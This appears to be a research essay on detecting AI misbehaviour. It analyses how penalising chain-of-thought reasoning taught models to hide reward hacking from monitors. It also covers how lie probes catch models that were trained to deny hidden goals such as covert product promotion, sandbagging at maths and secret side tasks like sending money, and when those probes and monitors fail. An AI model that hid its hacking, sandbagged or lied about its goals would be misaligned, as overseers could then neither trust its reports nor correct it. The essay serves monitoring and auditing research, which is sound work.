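Reward hacking means earning reward through a shortcut that the developers did not intend, such as special-casing the tests instead of fixing a program. Suppose a model sometimes does this and says so in its reasoning, and a developer penalises it whenever a monitor notices. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses incentives of this kind. If a violation earns extra reward $b$, the monitor detects it with probability $q$ and the penalty is $k$, training favours the violation whenever

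$$b>qk$$

When a monitor relies on the reasoning text, a model loses less reward by leaving its cheating out of that text than by no longer cheating. It keeps the reward from cheating, and the monitor is less likely to catch it. OpenAI observed this in 2025, when models it trained against a chain-of-thought monitor learned to misbehave in ways the monitor could not detect.

Google later came across a similar case by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning, and presents it as an example of why Google does not penalise a model's reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training,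 words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages are easier to compare as counts. If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
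|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell by only about 10%, while hacking vocabulary fell by 61%, probably because the model used fewer or milder words for the hacks it still mentioned. Unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, so hacking increased overall. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half. A monitor that read for meaning could still have caught almost two-thirds of the hacks.

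In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause, though Google compared only two runs. The result also depends on being able to recognise hacks from the solutions alone. There may be no such independent measure for a hidden goal, and a fall in open statements of the goal would then look like success.

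### Why OpenAI found no clear loss

OpenAI made a related mistake in training several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Some of its graders, the language models that help set the reward, could see the reasoning of the model being trained. OpenAI's analysis found no clear damage to monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis and explains its basis.

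Graders with access to the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders without it. The two agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. OpenAI's overall monitorability score also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same monitorability score, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. For that model, the affected graders handled 1.5% of the trajectories (complete runs that receive a reward).

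A simple model of reinforcement learning helps to explain why Google's result was different. Suppose each chain of thought becomes more or less probable in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below the average. Let $m$ be 1 if a chain contains a certain kind of statement and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the probability of such a chain. If graders see the reasoning in a fraction $f$ of the runs and subtract $\lambda$ whenever they find the statement, then $p$ changes with the amount of training $t$ as

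$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\mathrm{Cov}(R_0,m)-f\lambda\,p(1-p)$$

where $R_0$ is the reward without the penalty. The covariance is positive if chains with the statement tend to earn more than average.

In Google's run, $\lambda$ was large for mentions of hacking, which were also what Google counted. OpenAI's graders were not looking for a particular confession, so $\lambda$ was probably close to zero for most statements, and $f$ was only 0.015. OpenAI also measured a broad score, which might not change if one kind of statement disappeared. The two results are therefore compatible. OpenAI's result is good evidence that showing a small share of the reasoning to a grader that penalizes little of it does little general harm, but it is much weaker evidence about graders that penalize what they read.

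Redwood Research describes a case that OpenAI's evidence could miss. In it, a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and graders lower its score only when it does. Access to the reasoning would then change one score in a thousand. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so the comparison could not detect this change. Training would still make the rare statement less common. Dividing the penalty term by $p$ gives a relative decline of $f\lambda(1-p)$, which is nearly the same for a statement in 0.1% of chains as for one in 5%.

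The length of training matters too. With $f=0.015$, the penalty has as much effect as in a fully graded run 1.5% as long, which for a very large run may still be longer than an entire small run. OpenAI ran experiments in which various amounts of grading did not change certain properties of the reasoning, and all but one used more graded samples than any of the released models had received. Redwood Research finds this convincing for the properties tested but says rare mentions of misaligned goals could be more sensitive to grading. It puts the chance that the error suppressed such mentions at about 3%, and thinks the affected models' harmful actions are probably still visible in their reasoning.

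Anthropic's exposure was larger. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic trained Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The damage depends on what the reward function penalised as well as on the share exposed. One could measure it by comparing checkpoints from before and after the error, counting both instances of a behaviour and statements about it, as Google did for hacking.

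### Pressure without access to the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning from graders removes the penalty term but not the covariance. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training only on a model's outputs can still make its reasoning look safer than it is. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely. Rewarding the answer then reinforces the reasoning, and $\mathrm{Cov}(R_0,m)$ is negative for an incriminating statement.

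Bad arguments can also covary with reward. Baum argues that if violating a rule increases reward, training can reinforce reasoning that makes the violation seem acceptable, even when nobody grades the reasoning. This would fit Mythos 5's many invalid arguments that its target was simulated. Baum's claim is based on incentives, and testing it would require tracking whether such arguments become more common during training when violations increase reward.

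Other changes in training also affect monitoring. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that better pretraining and some architecture changes let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give models more control over how they write their reasoning. In OpenAI's earlier tests, however, reinforcement learning greatly reduced one OLMo model's control, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the training. Pachocki and colleagues call their measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but they expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-release tests, also finds that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

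If penalties teach one model to leave something out of its reasoning, a later model trained on that reasoning could pick up the omission without ever being penalized itself. Redwood Research thinks that this effect, or spillover from grading outputs, could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning. So even if a developer confirms that no grader saw a model's reasoning, training may still have taught the model to leave things out.

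Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage needs no labels and no monitor, so the model does not learn to evade one. It improved monitorability in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. In models with undamaged reasoning, both monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses.

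The reward is based on mutual information, which is known not to measure readability. If a model replaced every word with a code word, its reasoning would be exactly as informative about the output, but a monitor couldn't read it. The improvement in Bakker and Anwar's tests suggests that this did not happen, perhaps because the models started from ordinary language. A goal that has not yet affected any output is a harder case. Mentioning it would tell a reader nothing more about what the model is about to write, so the training would give the model no reason to reveal it.

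## Choosing and combining detectors for a hidden goal

A model that never writes its goal down may still have to lie about it when asked. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) trained probes to recognise statements that a model believes to be false, then tested them on models denying a hidden goal. Their work is the best evidence so far that activations can reveal a goal that the visible text does not. The paper also reports figures that readers can use to work out how far to trust a probe's alarm.

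### Training probes on known falsehoods

The training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, which differ in topic or format. For about three-quarters of the transcripts, the researchers took an existing conversation and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. The conversation shows whether the reply is false, so the same label holds for any competent model. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning, and the models under test generated almost none of the text.

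All four probe designs read six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The simplest fits one linear probe per layer at the last token and averages the six scores. Another does the same with small neural networks. The remaining two, EFC and the axial probe, read every token of the final question and answer. EFC uses the average activation and how activations vary together across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers. It has about 7 million parameters for a typical model, compared with roughly 25,000 for the six linear probes.

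To test a model, the researchers append a question and fill in the answer twice, once with the lie and once with the truth. With $f$ as the probe's output, the score is

$$s=f(\text{lying answer})-f(\text{truthful answer})$$

The subtraction removes anything that raises both outputs equally, such as a suspicious topic.

The main test of the probes as monitors used SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent carries out an ordinary task for a user. In half of the runs, the system prompt also tells the agent to pursue a hidden side task, such as sending $5,000 to a stranger. After each step, the researchers asked whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

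The difference was larger at a strict threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of innocent steps. The EFC probe then flagged 73% of the steps Qwen3.5-397B took after starting a side task in SHADE-Arena, while a monitor based on the open model Kimi K3 flagged at least 25 percentage points fewer. The choice of probe mattered about as much, since the axial probe flagged only 50%.

The monitors had less information than the probes. They were given neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, which spelled out the side task, while the probes read activations from a model that had the system prompt in its context. The probes did more than recognise that prompt, because steps before the side task began also had it in context but were labelled innocent. But the result doesn't show how probes compare with a monitor that reads the reasoning, which usually does much better than one that reads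 only actions.

### The same denial from two models

The more revealing test used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. Hollinsworth and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to steer enterprise customers towards renting hardware from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny this when asked. They compared its false denials with the same denials from another organism, which were true because that organism did not have the goal.

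The researchers deleted the reasoning, appended "Did you respond truthfully?" and applied the axial probe to each model's activations on the remaining text. The probe separated lies from true denials with an AUC of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the true denials.

The rule that activations add no information to the text assumes fixed weights. In this test the weights differ between the two models, and they decide whether a denial is a lie. If $x$ is the visible text, $\theta$ the weights, $a$ the activations and $y$ whether the denial is a lie, the rule becomes

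$$I(a;y)\le I(x,\theta;y)$$

If both models word their denials in the same way, then $I(x;y)=0$, and even a perfect reader of the visible text could only guess. The probe's information must come from the weights, through the activations they produce, because the models no longer had the written reasoning when they computed those activations. This goal therefore leaves a trace that does not depend on the chain of thought.

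The denials were similar in structure but not identical in wording, so differences in phrasing could have helped the probe. Giving both models exactly the same denial would rule this out. Each organism also had its own probe, and scores from different organisms are not on the same scale. A comparison within the Bird Labs model avoids that problem because it uses the same model and probe throughout, although the questions differ. In that comparison, the probe separated lies about the model's own goal from its true denials of other goals with an AUC of 99.7%. If both results were accidental, each would need a different explanation.

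Bird Labs was the easiest of eight organisms. The table shows five of them and the median of all eight, with a simpler detector, the self-report score, for comparison. This score measures how much more probability the model gives to "No" than to "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully.

| Hidden behaviour | AUC, axial probe | AUC, self-report | Lies the probe caught, at no more than 2% false positives |
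|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 99.7% | 99% | 94% |
| Covertly protects animals | 94% | 92% | 50% |
| Promotes itself | 90% | 91% | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 81% | 97% | 48% |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 63% | 72% | 5% |
| Median of eight | 91% | 91% | 40% |

On these denials, someone with access to token probabilities but not activations could do about as well as the probe. A detector with a high AUC can also miss most lies. The probe scored most lies about self-promotion higher than most honest answers, but at a strict threshold it caught only one in six.

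### What a lie probe can miss

The probe detects a known falsehood rather than a goal, so someone has to ask a question that the model can answer falsely. Hollinsworth and colleagues knew each goal when they wrote their questions. They also removed general questions, such as whether the model had any undisclosed triggers, because denying those would be a lie for every organism. An auditor who doesn't know the goal would probably begin with a general question like that.

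A model can also hide a goal without lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably mislead people with statements that are not false. A model may also not know what influenced it. In an experiment from *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), models chose whichever answer had a star beside it and then gave some other reason for the choice. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the cause of the choice. If so, the model believes its explanation, and there is no lie to detect. The small biases that spread through a chain of thought without being mentioned could escape a lie probe for the same reason.

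The selection of test cases also limits the result. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a lie only if a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged it from the model's reasoning, so a monitor that could read the reasoning would have caught every lie in the test. The probe found the goal without that text, but none of these cases involved a goal the model had kept out of its reasoning.

The maths organism shows the opposite failure. It wrote in its reasoning that it was trained to underperform and must not admit it, yet the probe barely separated its lies from its honest answers. When the previous turn contained an example of the model underperforming, the probe's AUC rose from 63% to 93%. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the behaviour. A simpler reading is that the added turn put a wrong answer in the visible text that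 contradicted the model's denial, and the probe was trained mostly on contradictions like that.

The relevant information seems to be spread over layers, and in some models over tokens as well, and these results do not identify a single "lying direction". On the goal denials, averaging linear probes over six layers gave a median AUC of 90%, almost the same as the axial probe, so a complicated probe was hardly necessary there. But in a comparison with somewhat different honest answers, linear probes on single layers had median AUCs of 74% to 86%, against 94% for the axial probe. On Kimi K3 in SHADE-Arena, the averaged linear probes reached 89%, while the axial and EFC probes both reached 98%.

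### Why earlier tests were less encouraging

Seven of the eight organisms came from *Did you lie?*, in which Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had found that probes worked badly on them. The team, at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted models that really lie. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may not be lying, because it may believe the claim or say it as a reflex. They therefore trained 13 organisms that reason openly about a hidden behaviour and then deny it. They also checked some of the beliefs on new tasks. For example, the model that assumes the user is a woman chose feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French.

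The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. When prompts told models to lie, the two activation probes and a classifier based on token probabilities scored between 81% and 85%. On the trained organisms they scored 65%, 52% and 50%, when guessing would score 50%. A judge that read the reasoning scored 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the reasoning to verify the lies.

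Part of this failure comes from the thresholds. The AUCs of the two activation probes fell only to 75%, so the probes still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not. But Cooney and colleagues had set the thresholds using ordinary chat responses, and those thresholds did not suit the new models. An auditor would have the same problem, because the right threshold for an unknown goal is also unknown.

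When Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the comparison as closely as they could, their axial probe had a median AUC of 94%, compared with 75% for the better of the earlier probes, though it did slightly worse than the earlier probe on the maths organism. Depending on which single layer is used for comparison, reading more layers and tokens explains either about half of the overall gain or all of it. The training data, the honest answers and the exact models also differed. More varied data alone may not be enough. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models to detect lies and reached an AUC of 95% on the kinds of lie in the training set, but only about 70% to 75% on other kinds, and combining datasets did not help.

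Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite a negative result about auditing agents from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This benchmark has 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. An AI agent questions each model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best tool, which uses another model to write varied openings for the target to continue.

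Tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with synthetic documents and the weaker of two methods for resisting confession. They lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models trained with the stronger method. Steering towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because steered models confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the wider problem that an agent can ignore or misread good evidence from a tool.

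AuditBench is weak evidence against lie probes because it didn't test any. Its main results also come from Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model. In addition, its agent had to discover an unknown goal, whereas a lie probe checks for a goal that someone has already thought of. Discovery tools and lie probes could be used in sequence. In one set of AuditBench runs, features from a sparse autoencoder pointed the agent towards AI regulation, and it found a bias on that subject in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16. An auditor could then ask the model about that bias and apply a lie probe to any denial. Neither paper tests this combination.

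### Where the goal shows in a given run

A hidden goal may show in the reasoning text, the activations, both, or neither, and each case can mislead an auditor in a different way.

| Where the goal shows | False assurance from a text monitor | False assurance from a probe | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The stated goal may not be the one that drives the behaviour | A low score looks like honesty | Resample without the statement, and probe again after an example of the behaviour |
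| Activations only | Clean reasoning looks like the absence of a goal | There is no alarm if nobody asks about the goal | Run the same text through a model without the goal and compare the scores |
| Both | Removing the words looks like a cure | Removing a direction looks like a cure | Combine steered and unsteered text with steering on and off |
| Neither | Clean runs seem to clear the whole model | Low scores seem to clear the whole model | Change the user, system prompt, tools and reasoning setting, and test behaviour directly |

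The maths organism belongs in the first row, and the Bird Labs model belongs in the third when its reasoning is intact. For a monitor that sees only the answers, deleting the reasoning moves the Bird Labs model to the second row.

The same model also illustrates the last row. Its training made the goal depend on the line of the system prompt that gives the customer's tier. The model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers' hardware questions, but never to free customers. The paper reproduces its reasoning for one free-tier denial, which contains no trace of the goal. The probe caught 94% of the enterprise denials but flagged only 2% of the free-tier ones, no more than its false-positive rate.

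The weights were identical in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, one that in a sense believes it has no hidden goal. On that view, both detectors were right about the run, but their results were not informative about the model. An auditor with a free account could question it for weeks and find nothing. Testing under a wider range of conditions might help the auditor find the goal, but a better probe would not.

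The table is for models that have not been trained against the detectors. Penalizing a model's reasoning during training can remove the signs that a text monitor needs, and training against a probe might remove the signs that the probe needs from the activations. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors on models trained against them, and they regard such tests as an important next step.

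### How many alarms are true

Suppose a company applies the Bird Labs probe to 100,000 transcripts, of which one in 1,000 contains a lie. The probe catches 94 of the 100 lies. It also flags 3% of the 99,900 honest transcripts, or 2,997. Only 94 of the 3,091 alarms are true, about 3%. If $\pi$ is the share of transcripts with a lie, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$P(\text{lie}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

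An alarm raises the probability of a lie from 0.1% to 3%. A 3% probability is useful for deciding what to examine next, but far too low to justify accusing a model of deception.

A second detector can examine the flagged transcripts. Assume that it has the same recall and false-positive rate, and that the company acts only when both detectors raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, both wrongly flag an honest transcript with probability $f^2$, or 0.09%. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, this becomes

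$$P(\text{both wrong}\mid\text{honest})=f^2+\rho f(1-f)$$

The table applies the same correlation to the lies that the detectors miss.

| Correlation of errors | Lies that both flag | Honest transcripts that both flag | Share of joint alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 89 | 381 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 91 | 1,543 | 6% |
| 1 | 94 | 2,997 | 3% |

If two detectors make independent errors, using both raises the share of alarms that are correct from almost none to about half, but misses six more lies. A correlation of just 0.1 between their errors removes most of that benefit, and a correlation of 1 removes all of it.

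The detectors' errors are probably correlated, because an honest transcript can look suspicious to any detector. In BashArena, some honest agents switched off a firewall while fixing a problem, which resembles one of the side tasks, so a monitor or a probe could easily flag it. Detectors that depend on the same reasoning text probably share more errors, so a chain-of-thought monitor should work better with a probe applied after deleting the reasoning than with one that uses it. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not report how often probes and monitors err on the same transcripts. A developer could measure this by running both on known honest transcripts, but would need a large number of them. If the errors were independent, 10,000 transcripts would produce only about nine joint false alarms.

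Longer agent runs are more likely to contain a false alarm, because each step is another chance for one. Honest SHADE-Arena runs by Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 31 steps. At a false-positive rate of 1% per step, about 27% of runs that long would contain at least one false alarm if errors were independent across steps. The share would be lower if errors clustered in a few runs.

The absence of an alarm matters more when an auditor wants to show that a model is safe. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will let auditors be, for example, 95% sure that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Suppose an auditor starts out 90% sure that a model has no such belief. When asked, the model denies having the goal, and the probe does not flag the denial. With the detection rates for Bird Labs, the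 auditor should then be 99.3% sure. With the median organism's 40% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, the figure is 93.6%, and with the maths organism's 5% recall it is 90.3%. The auditor does not know beforehand which of these rates applies to the goal being tested. Asking more questions about the same goal would help only to the extent that the probe's misses are independent, and if the goal is inactive during the test, the probe would miss it every time.
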